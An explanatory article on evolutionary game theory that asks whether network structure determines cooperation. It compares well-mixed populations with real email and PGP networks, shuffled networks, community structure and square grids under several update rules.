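# Does Network Structure Alone Determine Cooperation? Evolutionary Games on Networks and in Well-Mixed Populations

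## What is a cooperation level, and what does a well-mixed population produce?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play a game against one another. Strategies that score better spread, because successful players leave more offspring or because other players copy them. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the theory into biology in 1973 with a paper on animal conflict, and economists, sociologists and physicists have since taken it up. Much of the work is about cooperation, meaning behaviour that lowers a player's own payoff and raises someone else's. Cooperation dies out in the simplest models, which assume a well-mixed population, where every player is equally likely to meet every other. Animals and people mostly meet the same few neighbours, though, so since the early 1990s researchers have also placed players on networks, where each plays only with those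 it is linked to. Compared with a well-mixed population, a network sometimes raises the level of cooperation, sometimes lowers it, and sometimes changes only the time taken to reach it.

### The games

Two players meet, and each either cooperates or defects. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S. Fixing the other two payoffs at 1 and 0 loses little generality. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* that adding a constant to every payoff does not alter the standard dynamics, and multiplying every payoff by a positive number alters only their speed. Any two-strategy game in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection therefore reduces to a pair (T, S). For networks, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) point out in *Evolutionary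 game theory* that an added constant does matter when players have unequal numbers of neighbours, since a player with twenty neighbours collects it twenty times.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0. Suppose two strangers agree to swap goods by post, and each can send either the goods or an empty box. Each does better by sending an empty box, whatever the other does. Both therefore send empty boxes and end up worse off than if both had sent the goods.

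If each parcel costs its sender c and is worth b to the receiver, with b larger than c, the swap becomes the donation game. Mutual cooperation gives each player b − c, a lone cooperator gets −c and a lone defector gets b. Dividing by b − c gives T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c), so T = 1 − S and the game depends only on the ratio b/c. With b = 3 and c = 1, T is 1.5 and S is −0.5.

In the Snowdrift game, T is above 1 and S is between 0 and 1. A snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers, and either can shovel. Each would prefer that the other did the work, but if the other stays in the car, shoveling alone is better than remaining stuck.

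The Stag Hunt, which goes back to a story of Rousseau's, has T below 1 and S below 0. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes for a hare while the other waits for the stag gets less than a share of the stag, and the one who waits gets nothing. Each player's best move is to do what the other does. In the remaining case, the Harmony game, T is below 1 and S is above 0. Cooperating is then the better move whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

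### Everyone meets everyone

Let x be the fraction of cooperators. In a large well-mixed population a player meets a cooperator with probability x, so a cooperator earns f_C = x + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns f_D = xT. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts from generations: a strategy's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the mean fitness of the population. A strategy that beats the mean grows and one that falls short shrinks. If the change per generation is small, the steps merge into a differential equation, the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. Without a positive factor that affects only the speed, it reads dx/dt = x(f_C − f), where f is the mean payoff, x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. Putting in the payoffs gives

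dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) = x(1 − x)[S − (S + T − 1)x].

Copying leads to the same equation as reproduction. Suppose a player compares scores with one random other player and, if the other scored higher, copies that player's strategy with probability proportional to the difference. When cooperators score higher, a defector looks at a cooperator in a fraction x(1 − x) of all comparisons and switches at a rate proportional to f_C − f_D. Cooperation therefore grows in proportion to x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), the right-hand side of the equation. Schlag proved this result in 1998.

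The sign of the bracket determines whether the fraction of cooperators, x, rises or falls. The bracket is a straight line in x that runs from S when nobody cooperates to 1 − T when everybody does, so the signs of those two numbers determine the result. If the line crosses zero, it does so at x* = S/(S + T − 1), where cooperators and defectors earn the same.

| Game | Near x = 0 cooperators | Near x = 1 cooperators | Well-mixed result |
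|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | lose ground | lose ground | everyone defects |
| Snowdrift | gain | lose ground | stable mixture at x* |
| Stag Hunt | lose ground | gain | all defect below x*, all cooperate above it |
| Harmony | gain | gain | everyone cooperates |

In a Snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, the formula gives x* = 0.5/1 = 0.5. At 40% cooperators, a cooperator earns 0.70 and a defector 0.60, so cooperation spreads. At 60%, a cooperator earns 0.80 and a defector 0.90, so cooperation declines. The population settles at 50% cooperators, where everyone earns 0.75, less than the 1 each would earn under full cooperation.

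In a Stag Hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, x* = −0.6/−1.4, or about 0.43, but the population moves away from this point. At 40% cooperators, a cooperator earns 0.04 and a defector earns 0.08, so cooperation collapses. At 50%, a cooperator earns 0.20 and a defector earns 0.10, so cooperation takes over completely. A cooperation level in a Stag Hunt therefore means little without the starting fraction. Roca and colleagues computed their well-mixed baseline from starting fractions of one third, one half and two thirds. In this game, the first ends with no cooperators and the other two end with only cooperators.

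### From random meetings to neighbours

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the replicator equation: the population is infinite, players meet at random, nobody mutates, and strategies grow in proportion to payoff differences. On a network, players no longer meet at random. Each player occupies a node, plays with every neighbour in each round, and adds up the payoffs or, in some models, averages them. A well-mixed population is the special case in which every player is linked to every other.

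On any other network, a player's payoff depends on who its neighbours are, not just on x. In the donation game with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, if everyone has four neighbours, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 1.5. In a well-mixed population both would face the same x, and the defector would always earn more. On a network, a cooperator can earn more if cooperators are clustered together. Nowak and May's grid simulations made this effect famous in 1992.

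When all players have the same number of neighbours, adding payoffs differs from averaging them only in how strongly payoffs count, according to Maciejewski and colleagues. When some players have many more neighbours than others, adding favours the well-connected and can determine the result.

The update rule determines what players do with their scores. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, regard the replicator dynamics as the natural choice in biology, where payoff can stand for reproductive success, but expect that social and economic applications may need other rules. Four rules recur in the literature, and they can lead to very different outcomes for the same player. To compare them, we can take the defector from the last example, who scored 1.5, and give it four neighbours, the cooperator who scored 2.5 and three defectors who scored 1.5, 1.5 and 0.

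- Under unconditional imitation, a player copies the best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour scored higher. The defector turns cooperator for certain.
- Under the replicator rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and copies a higher scorer with probability proportional to the payoff difference. Roca and colleagues divide the difference by the largest one possible, which is 8 here. The defector looks at the cooperator with probability 1/4 and then copies with probability 1/8, so the chance of a switch is 1 in 32.
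- Under best response, a player chooses the strategy that would pay most against the neighbours' last moves. Against one cooperator and three defectors, defecting pays 1.5 and cooperating −0.5. The defector stays a defector, as any player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would.
- Under the death-birth rule, a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the place in proportion to fitness. Let fitness be 1 plus a small number δ times the payoff. If the defector dies, the cooperator takes the place with probability (1 + 2.5δ)/(4 + 5.5δ), which is 0.25 at δ = 0 and about 0.253 at δ = 0.01.

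Selection is weak when δ is very small, so the game only slightly affects a process that is mostly chance. Theorists favour this case because the mathematics is easier. The death-birth rule above is the one in Wang and Su (2026), *Public goods games on any population structure*; Roca and colleagues use the same name for a rule under which the player's own strategy also competes. Best response can also bring back a strategy that no neighbour uses, which the other three rules cannot do because they rely on copying. Roca and colleagues note that on a complete network the choice of rule generally does not change where the population ends up. In a structured population, the choice can matter a great deal.

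Researchers describe large networks by a few summary statistics. A player's degree is its number of neighbours. The mean degree averages this over all players, and the degree distribution gives the share of players with each degree. A ring of 100 players and a star with one hub linked to 99 others have almost the same mean degree (2 and 1.98), but everyone in the ring has two neighbours, while almost everyone in the star has one. The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of the same player are also neighbours of each other. It is zero in both the ring and the star. On a square grid it is zero if each player has four neighbours, and 3/7 if diagonal neighbours also count, because 12 of the 28 pairs among a player's eight neighbours are linked. Assortativity is the tendency of players to link to others of similar degree. The star is the extreme opposite case, since every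 link joins the hub to a player with only one neighbour.

These statistics are hard to vary one at a time. Wang and Su vary the mean degree with random networks, clustering with small-world networks (rings where players link to those nearby, with some links rewired at random), and the spread of degrees with scale-free networks (a few hubs and many players with few links). They caution that making degrees more unequal may also change the clustering.

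### Two ways to measure success

Simulation studies mostly report the cooperation level, which is the fraction of players who cooperate once the dynamics has settled, or the average of that fraction over a stated period. Roca and colleagues simulate 10,000 players, with cooperators and defectors placed at random. Each player updates its strategy once per time step, exactly or on average, for 10,000 steps. The cooperation level is the average over the last 1,000 steps and over 100 runs.

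Mathematical work more often follows a single player. Allen and Tarnita (2012), in *Measures of success in a class of evolutionary models*, show for a broad class of finite populations that without mutation one strategy always takes over in the end. The natural question is then the fixation probability: the chance that one cooperator, in a random place among N − 1 defectors, ends up replacing the whole population's strategy. If payoffs had no influence, this chance would be 1/N, because exactly one of the N original players ends up as the common ancestor and, on average over positions, each has the same claim. Selection favours cooperation, in this usage, when the fixation probability exceeds 1/N. For a well-mixed population there is an exact formula, which Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, derive by treating the number of cooperators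 as a random walk between 0 and N:

ρ_C = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r_(N−1)),

where r_i is a defector's fitness divided by a cooperator's when there are i cooperators. If all the ratios are 1, the denominator is N and the benchmark reappears. A second test compares ρ_C with ρ_D, the chance that a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators.

The cooperation level and the fixation probability can lead to opposite conclusions about the same game, partly because they assume different starting populations. In the Stag Hunt with the threshold at 0.43, a population that starts half and half ends in full cooperation. The fixation probability instead concerns a single newcomer, for which Nowak and colleagues derived the "one-third rule" in 2004. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* gives the rule in this form: under weak selection, a newcomer in such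 a game has a fixation probability above 1/N if the resident strategy attracts less than a third of all possible starting fractions. Defection attracts 43% of them, so a lone cooperator's fixation probability is below 1/N. A lone defector's is lower still, since cooperation attracts 57%, so comparing the two newcomers favours cooperation. Allen and Tarnita give the ratio ρ_C/ρ_D as a product of fitness ratios over every possible mixture. Under weak selection in a large population, this ratio exceeds 1 when the cooperators' payoff advantage, averaged over all mixtures, is positive. That average is (1 + S − T)/2, here 0.1.

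Cooperation measures can also disagree because they cover different lengths of time, and Snowdrift shows this best. Each strategy does well while it is rare, so a lone cooperator and a lone defector can both have a better than 1/N chance of taking over, and neither probability reveals that a mixture can last. For T = 1.8, S = 0.2 and a payoff of 0.01 for mutual defection, Roca and colleagues show that the replicator equation predicts 19% cooperators. A finite population ends in full defection from almost any start, but the time this takes grows exponentially with N, and until then the population stays near the mixture. A simulation of reasonable length will therefore show about 19% cooperators, even though the level eventually falls to zero. Antal and Scheuring find the same division in general. Compared with takeover by pure chance from a single player, takeover is fast when at least one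 pure strategy is stable and slow when the stable state is coexistence. Takeover by chance needs N(N − 1) replacements on average. For 10,000 players that is about 10,000 replacements each, already as long as an entire run by Roca and colleagues.

The measures agree again when mutation is rare. The population then spends nearly all its time in full cooperation or full defection, and the share it spends in full cooperation is ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D). Allen and Tarnita prove that in this limit cooperators make up more than half of the long-run average exactly when ρ_C exceeds ρ_D. With frequent mutation, one condition can hold without the other. Maciejewski and colleagues show that on networks with hubs, mutant cooperators and mutant defectors may arise at different rates if players add up their payoffs, and the comparison then has to weight each fixation probability by its rate. So a theorem that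 a network favours cooperation and a simulation that finds little cooperation on the same network can both be correct.

### What "determine" would have to mean

Whether network structure alone determines cooperation involves three questions. The first is whether a network reaches a different cooperation level from a well-mixed population, or gives a lone cooperator a different chance of taking over, when the game, update rule and starting fraction are the same. The second is whether summary statistics capture the difference, so that two networks with the same mean degree, degree distribution, clustering and assortativity produce the same outcome. The third is whether structure changes the result or only the time a population takes to reach it. In the Snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, for example, a network might settle at 0.3 instead of the well-mixed level of 0.5, or it might settle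 at 0.5 after many more rounds.

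## Can networks with similar statistics end with different levels of cooperation?

Two networks can look similar in their global statistics and still end with very different levels of cooperation, as Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008) found for two networks of real people in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*. "Mesoscopic" refers to the scale of groups, between the single player and the whole network. Measuring a real population's degrees, clustering and assortativity is therefore not always enough to predict its cooperation level.

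### Email users and key signers

One network consists of 1,133 email users at Rovira i Virgili University in Tarragona, Spain, and a link joins two users if each wrote to the other at least once. According to *uni_email* (2020), an entry in the online network catalogue Netzschleuder, the data exclude messages sent to more than 50 recipients, so circulars create no links. The other network consists of 10,680 users of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program. PGP users sign one another's public keys to vouch for the owners' identities, and a link joins two users who signed each other's keys.

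Lozano and colleagues set S to 0 and vary T from 1 to 2, which puts the game on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. In total, a cooperator earns 1 for each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earns T for each. Each player starts as a cooperator with probability one half, and all players update simultaneously by unconditional imitation. After 750 rounds, the simulation averages the fraction of cooperators over another 500 rounds. They run the simulation 1,000 times for each value of T.

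In a well-mixed population, every defector in this game outscores every cooperator, so all players copy a defector and cooperation disappears after one round. Any cooperation that survives on the two networks therefore depends on their structure.

On the email network nearly everyone cooperates when the temptation T is just above 1, and the level then falls steadily to about 15% as T approaches 2. On the PGP network the level varies by at most 10% over the whole range, except at T = 2. Lozano and colleagues suggest that an organisation built like the email network would do very well under moderate temptation, while one built like the PGP network would always contain some defectors but would keep its cooperators under almost any temptation.

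### Shuffling the links

To find out where the difference comes from, Lozano and colleagues shuffled both networks by degree-preserving randomisation. They repeatedly picked two players at random, picked one neighbour of each, and swapped those neighbours. If Ann is linked to Bob and Carl to Dora, a swap links Ann to Dora and Carl to Bob. Each player keeps the same number of neighbours, but after many swaps those neighbours are random and any groups in the network disappear.

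The two shuffled networks gave very similar curves. Compared with its shuffled version, the real email network had more cooperation when T was near 1 and less when T was near 2. The PGP network, by contrast, had less cooperation than its shuffled version at low T and more at high T.

The shuffled networks still differ almost tenfold in size, and each keeps its own degree distribution, yet they behave alike. So neither size nor degree distribution can produce the gap by itself, and the cause has to involve how the links are arranged. Lozano and colleagues looked for it in the networks' community structure.

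### Local hubs and links between groups

Lozano and colleagues divided each network into communities by maximising modularity, the fraction of links that fall inside groups minus the fraction expected if the same players were linked at random. The email network has many links between communities, and the members of a community have roughly equal numbers of neighbours inside it. The PGP network has few links between communities, and many of its communities have a local hub, a member linked to most of the others. The gap in number of links between a community's best-connected member and its average member, divided by the average, was about 5 in the email communities and ranged from 5 to 35 in the PGP communities.

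A local hub can make cooperation in its community insensitive to T. Suppose a cooperating hub has 30 cooperating neighbours and one of them switches to defection. The hub still earns 29, while a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns only 8 even at T = 2. The hub's other neighbours therefore keep copying it, and the defector returns to cooperation in the next round. Without hubs, T matters much more. A cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours earns 10, while a rival defector with six earns 6.6 at T = 1.1 but 11.4 at T = 1.9.

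Lozano and colleagues then built four artificial networks, each with 10,000 players in 75 communities. In some networks, the communities are Erdős–Rényi graphs, which have no hubs because every pair of members is linked with the same probability. In the others, they are Barabási–Albert graphs, which develop hubs because new members are more likely to link to well-connected ones.

| Network | Inside each community | Probability of links between communities | Cooperation as T rises |
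|---|---|---|---|
| A (like email) | no hubs | 0.05 | falls, more steeply than on the email network |
| B | hubs | 0.00035 | high |
| C | no hubs | 0.00075 | lower maximum, sharp fall |
| D (like PGP) | hubs | 0.000015 | stays near 50% |

One table in the published paper swaps the descriptions of B and C, as does its counterpart in the preprint. The text, the figure caption and the degree distributions in that table all match the descriptions given here.

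Lozano and colleagues infer from these results that local hubs make cooperation robust against temptation, and that links between communities mainly raise the level of cooperation. A flat curve requires neither the assortativity nor the clustering of the real PGP network, since network D has an assortativity of −0.31, compared with +0.24 for the PGP network, and clustering is below 0.1 in all four artificial networks.

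However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of hubs from the effect of having far fewer links per player. Each community has about 133 members, so linking each pair with probability 0.15, as in A and C, gives a player about 20 neighbours inside the community. In the hub communities, where each newcomer brings three links, a player has about six on average. The labels for connection between communities are also inconsistent, since the "high" probability for B is less than half the "low" probability for C.

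Lozano and colleagues repeated the simulations with a rule that copies in proportion to payoff differences and found the same pattern, with a somewhat steeper fall on both networks. They expect best response to be an exception, since it generally leads to the well-mixed outcome. They conclude that network structure must be taken into account because "aggregate characteristics may not give clues to understanding their behavior".

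### How alike were the two networks?

The aggregate characteristics were less alike than this conclusion suggests. Lozano and colleagues list each network's size, degree distribution, clustering and assortativity, and only the clustering closely matches. The degrees come from other sources. *Correlation distances in social networks* (2022) gives the PGP network 24,316 links, while the online catalogue Netzschleuder lists 5,451 for the email network. The email network's largest degree comes from *ia-email-univ (Interaction Networks)* in Network Repository, another online catalogue.

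| | Email | PGP |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,133 | 10,680 |
| Mean degree | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Largest degree | 71 | 205 |
| Degree distribution | exponential | power law, steeper above 40 neighbours |
| Assortativity | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Average clustering (Lozano and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Email users have twice as many neighbours as PGP users on average, and whether the two networks match in clustering depends on the definition. Network Repository lists the email network's average clustering as 0.22 and the share of its connected triples that close into triangles as 0.17. For the PGP network, *Clustering in complex networks. II. Percolation properties* gives an overall value of 0.5. The definitions probably differ in how they treat players with a single neighbour, who have no pair of neighbours to check. Counting these players as zero gives a lower average than leaving them out.

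The two original networks have different statistics, so comparing them shows little about whether statistics determine cooperation. The shuffling is better evidence because it compares each network with a copy in which every player keeps the same degree. It shows that degrees alone do not determine the cooperation level under unconditional imitation. But it destroys communities, clustering and assortativity at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The PGP network's low mean degree may still matter in combination with how its links are arranged, for instance because a sparse network has more dead ends.

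### Traps in the PGP network

*Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks* (Roca, Lozano and colleagues, 2010), a later study by an overlapping group, examined the shuffling more closely. It simulated the full range of games with T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1 on the same two networks, under both unconditional imitation and the replicator rule. The PGP network stood out most in the Stag Hunt.

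They followed the line S = −T, where the well-mixed threshold x* is simply T. A well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors therefore ends in full cooperation if T is below 0.5 and in full defection if T is above it. On networks where all players have similar degrees, clusters of cooperators can form and grow. This can raise the T at which the outcome switches to as high as 0.7, but the switch is still sharp. The email network behaved in much the same way. On the PGP network, the cooperation level declined gradually as T rose, and over a wide range of T every run failed to reach coordination and ended in a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors.

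Roca, Lozano and colleagues then shuffled the PGP network under increasingly strict constraints. When they kept only the degrees, the mixtures disappeared. When they also kept the number of links between players of any two given degrees, which fixes the assortativity, the mixtures appeared only in a narrow range around T = 0.6. Finally, they kept the total number of triangles as well, which together with the degrees fixes the clustering coefficient of the whole network. The mixtures still did not return.

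This comparison is much better controlled than the one between email and PGP. The PGP network and its last shuffled copy have the same size, the same degree for every player, and the same assortativity and overall clustering, yet for many Stag Hunts one stays mixed while the other reaches agreement. They do differ in a finer statistic, because the shuffling moved triangles away from players with few neighbours. A shuffle that also kept the degree pattern of every three connected players reproduced the original behaviour. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because so few exchanges satisfy the constraint that the shuffled network was almost identical to the original, including its communities.

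Roca, Lozano and colleagues explain this by a "topological trap". Consider a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and n defecting neighbours that have no other cooperating neighbours. The cooperator earns 1 + nS and each of those defectors earns T, so cooperation can spread onward only if T < 1 + nS. On the line S = −T, this means T < 1/(n + 1). Cooperation passes along a simple chain if T is below 1/2, through a fork with two branches if T is below 1/3, and through one with three branches if T is below 1/4. As T rises, cooperation is blocked at one kind of junction after another, so the cooperation level declines gradually.

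A junction stops cooperation only if there is no way around it. Roca, Lozano and colleagues found that players in tree-like parts of the network, where no second route exists, were far more common in the PGP network than in the email network. Shuffling only the links of players who have a neighbour of higher degree was enough to remove the mixtures, while shuffling the remaining players' links had little effect. Artificial scale-free networks showed the same pattern. Coordination failed over a wide range of T when the mean degree was 2, which makes such a network a tree, but did not fail at all when the mean degree was 4 or 8, although clustering was below 0.01 in all three cases.

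The same kind of sum may explain the flat PGP curve in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With S = 0, a defector who touches one cooperator earns T. For any T between 1 and 2, that is more than a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns (1) and less than a cooperator with two earns (2). In sparse regions where defectors touch only one cooperator, raising the temptation T therefore has no effect until T = 2, the only value at which the level of cooperation on the PGP network changed.

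The 2010 results narrow the original explanation, because traps are smaller than communities and the artificial trees had no communities built into them. Roca, Lozano and colleagues regard traps and communities as related. Loosely connected communities with hubs are a first sign that a network may contain traps, but traps can also lie inside a community. Their wider survey also makes the PGP network look like the exception. Across the full range of games, they found no significant difference between the email network and its shuffled version, although the 2008 study had found one along the line S = 0.

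Simulations on other networks give conflicting results on whether communities help cooperation. *Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection* (2014) reports a benefit but cites an earlier comparison in which communities usually inhibited cooperation. According to *Establishing social cooperation* (2017), cooperation can become the norm when a society consists of small communities and hubs provide most of the links between them. *Structural heterogeneity mediates the effect of community structure on cooperation* varied the maximum number of links per player and found that the effect of communities depends on how unequally links are distributed among players. This may explain some of the conflicting results, since adding communities to a network with hubs is a different intervention from adding them to a network without hubs.

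### Exact results when selection is weak

In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) calculate the effect of communities under weak selection, using the donation game with averaged payoffs and the death-birth rule. For each network they compute a critical benefit-to-cost ratio, b*. If b* is positive, selection favours cooperation (ρ_C > ρ_D) whenever b/c is above b*. If b* is negative, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

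For a single group in which everyone is linked to everyone, b* is negative. Joining two such groups of n players by one link makes b* positive, but it grows like n², so cooperation in groups of 100 requires a b/c of about 10,000. If the groups are instead connected through a chain of two intermediate players, b* grows only like 4n, which is about 400 for groups of 100. Within a single group, cooperators help their own rivals. With two groups, one can consist of cooperators and the other of defectors. The cooperators then earn b − c each while the defectors earn nothing, and the connection lets the more successful group spread.

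Groups built around a single hub benefit even more from being joined. One star never favours cooperation, but two equal stars joined at their hubs have a b* of 5/2, whatever their size. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues also divided four real friendship networks, including those of a karate club and a high school, into communities. In all four, b* was more favourable for the whole network than for any of its communities alone.

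The exact method requires solving one equation for every pair of players, which for the PGP network would mean 57 million equations. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, in *Evolution of Cooperation on Large Networks with Community Structure*, therefore derived an approximation:

b* ≈ (N − 2h) / (N/μ − 2h),

where N is the number of players, μ the mean degree, and h the mean of the squared degrees divided by the square of the mean degree. If all degrees are equal, h is 1. The formula contains nothing about who is linked to whom. Even so, it came very close to the exact value on ten families of artificial networks, with 10,000 networks in each, including two families with communities and several with hubs.

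This suggests that communities often matter under weak selection only through how many neighbours players have. In a network with nearly equal degrees, b* is negative when players are linked to more than about half of the population. It is therefore negative for a dense community by itself, but positive when the community is part of a larger population, because the same neighbours are then a smaller share of the whole. For 100 players in two communities, with 80% of the pairs inside each linked and hardly any links between them, b* is about 200. With four communities it is about 33. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives a similar kind of condition for communities in which all members have the same degree. Under the death-birth rule, b/c has to exceed an average of the communities' degrees.

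In large sparse networks, the formula gives a b* close to the mean degree. If the formula holds for the two networks in the 2008 study, the email network needs a b/c of roughly 10 and the PGP network roughly 5. Mean degree would then be the main difference between them under weak selection, although it did not explain the gap under unconditional imitation.

The formula can also fail badly, as the two groups of 100 show. With a direct link between them, the mean degree is 99.0 and the formula gives about 9,900, close to the exact result. With the two go-betweens, the mean degree is 98.0 and nearly all players have the same number of neighbours as before. The formula now gives about 4,900, but the exact b* is about 400. Adding two players, for a total of 202, barely changes the statistics but lowers the true threshold by a factor of about 25. A formula that performs well on average across randomly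 generated networks can therefore still be wrong for a particular network whose groups depend on a few go-betweens.

Unequal contacts can create groups even when the links stay the same. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies weak selection under a rule that draws a parent from the whole population, with a probability that rises with payoff, and lets its offspring replace a neighbour. Under this rule, cooperation is never favoured on a network where all players have the same degree and all links have equal weight. Chowdhury gives the links different weights, so that some pairs meet and replace each other more often. A player whom neighbours seldom replace can then keep its strategy for a long time while nearby players repeatedly copy it. This player holds a group together as a local hub does in a PGP community, but through the strength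 of its contacts rather than their number.

Two such groups compete as wholes, and cooperators in one earn b − c while defectors in the other earn nothing. Chowdhury proves that, for any given b/c above 1, any network of six or more players with a path through all of them can be weighted so that selection favours cooperation. The closer b/c is to 1, the more unequal the weights have to be. Each group needs its protected player and at least two followers, so populations of fewer than six are too small to hold two groups. For five players in a line, with the first cooperator placed at random, no choice of weights brings the b/c threshold below 7.

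## Why does a grid differ from a random network in which everyone has as many neighbours?

Cooperation can reach very different levels on a grid and on a random network, even if every player has eight neighbours in both, because a player's neighbours on a grid are often neighbours of each other. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square grid, with S = 0 and T between 1 and 2. Each player played the eight players around it, and then all players updated at once by unconditional imitation, a rule that would end cooperation after one round in a well-mixed population. On the grid, cooperators survived by forming clusters, where they mostly played each other.

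### What happens on the grid

*Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) describes such simulations on a 100 by 100 grid whose edges wrap around, so no player is at a border. Up to T = 1.55, most players cooperate, with thin lines of defectors running between them. At T = 1.65, most players defect. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break up, but the fraction of cooperators stays close to 30%. At T = 1.70, only a few small clusters of cooperators remain, and the pattern barely changes.

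Most of the difference comes from the scores along boundaries between cooperators and defectors. On a straight boundary, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, the defectors on the boundary copy the cooperators, and the cooperators advance. Defectors do better at corners, because a defector at the corner of a square of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. When T is above 8/5, that exceeds 8, the most a cooperator can earn.

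When T is below 8/5, only clusters of cooperators can keep growing, and when T is above 5/3, only clusters of defectors can. Both can grow in the narrow range between these values, which produces the changing patterns and the steady 30% cooperation. According to Nowak, most starting conditions in this range lead to the same 30%, whereas at other values of T the final level depends strongly on the start.

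Defectors also survive at low T. In a line of defectors one player wide, each has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6T. The cooperators beside the line earn only 5, so the defectors never copy them. When T exceeds 4/3, 6T is more than the 8 earned by cooperators one row further out, so the cooperators beside the line defect too. The line is now three players wide and the players on its edges earn only 3T, so it shrinks back to one in the next round. At T = 1.35 the lines alternate between these two widths.

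Nowak and May also let each player play against itself, which gives every cooperator an extra point. Szabó and Fáth put the two thresholds at 9/5 and 2 with self-play, and at 8/5 and 5/3 without it. All thresholds below are for games without self-play.

### Does it matter that everyone moves at once?

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected to simultaneous updating because people and animals have no common clock. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations on a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators with one defector in the centre, and simultaneous updating produced the same symmetrical pattern. When they let at most one player update at a time, with scores changing continuously, every player defected within about a hundred generations. They reported the same result for any start with at least one defector, and doubted that such simulations reveal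 much about real cooperation. More players cooperated when they acted one at a time on outdated scores, and longer delays raised cooperation further.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994), in *More Spatial Games*, replied by comparing discrete with continuous time and deterministic with random copying, and by working out when cooperators and defectors coexist. Nowak's 2006 chapter gives a counterexample to the idea that cooperation requires all players to update at the same time. At T = 1.59, a single 3 by 3 block of cooperators spreads through a population of defectors even though players update one at a time, in random order.

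The two results are consistent. Updating in random order makes boundaries ragged, and ragged boundaries have more corners, where defectors do well. This matters most in the range of payoffs where cooperators gain along straight boundaries and lose at corners. Huberman and Glance reproduced a symmetrical pattern typical of that range, so they had probably chosen payoffs within it.

On the grid with eight neighbours, Szabó and Fáth also compared simultaneous copying with slightly noisy copying by one player at a time. With one player copying at a time and slight noise, cooperators died out at a lower T, frozen patterns disappeared, and the final level of cooperation no longer depended on the initial state. Hauert (2002) found that the timing of updates hardly mattered on grids, whereas more randomness in copying brought results closer to those of a well-mixed population. Huberman and Glance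 were therefore right that the patterns depend on simultaneous updating, but cooperation on a grid can survive without it.

### Same size and degree, different links

To measure the effect of a grid's layout, Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, compared a 100 by 100 grid in which each player has eight neighbours with a random regular network, in which 10,000 players also have eight neighbours each but the links are otherwise random. On both networks, about half the players cooperate at the start, S is 0, and all players update at once by unconditional imitation. For each T, Segovia-Martin ran 1,000 simulations of 100 steps on each network and averaged the final fraction of cooperators. The traps in the title are small groups of cooperators that defectors cannot invade, and they differ from the dead ends that Roca, Lozano and colleagues found in the PGP network.

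| T | Grid | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| 1.15 | 0.882 | 0.635 |
| 1.30 | 0.903 | 0.434 |
| 1.45 | 0.880 | 0.190 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 | 0.0003 |

Cooperation levels on the two networks are nearly equal at T = 1.10. At T = 1.55, almost nine in ten players on the grid cooperate, but only three in a thousand do on the random network. Since every player has eight neighbours in both cases, neither mean degree nor the degree distribution can explain the gap. The clustering coefficient, however, is 3/7 on the grid and close to zero on the random network.

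The cooperation level changes in steps as T increases. On each network, Segovia-Martin's results are identical to the last digit within three groups of T values: 1.65 and 1.66; 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70; and every value from 1.80 to 1.95. This happens because unconditional imitation depends only on which score is higher. Cooperators earn whole numbers and defectors earn multiples of T, so the order of scores changes only when T passes a fraction such as 8/5 or 5/3. T = 1.60 is exactly 8/5, so a defector with five cooperating neighbours ties with the best possible cooperator, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties. The value at 1.65 is therefore a better guide to the range between 8/5 and 5/3 than the 0.43 at 1.60.

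### How defection spreads on each network

The random network loses cooperation sooner because defectors there have more cooperators to exploit. If one player defects in a population of cooperators, it earns 8T, more than anyone around it, so its eight neighbours copy it.

On the grid these nine defectors form a square and lower each other's payoffs. The centre now earns nothing, the middle of each side earns 3T and the corners earn 5T. Nowak shows that the square shrinks back to one defector if T is below 7/5, keeps its size between 7/5 and 8/5, and expands only above 8/5.

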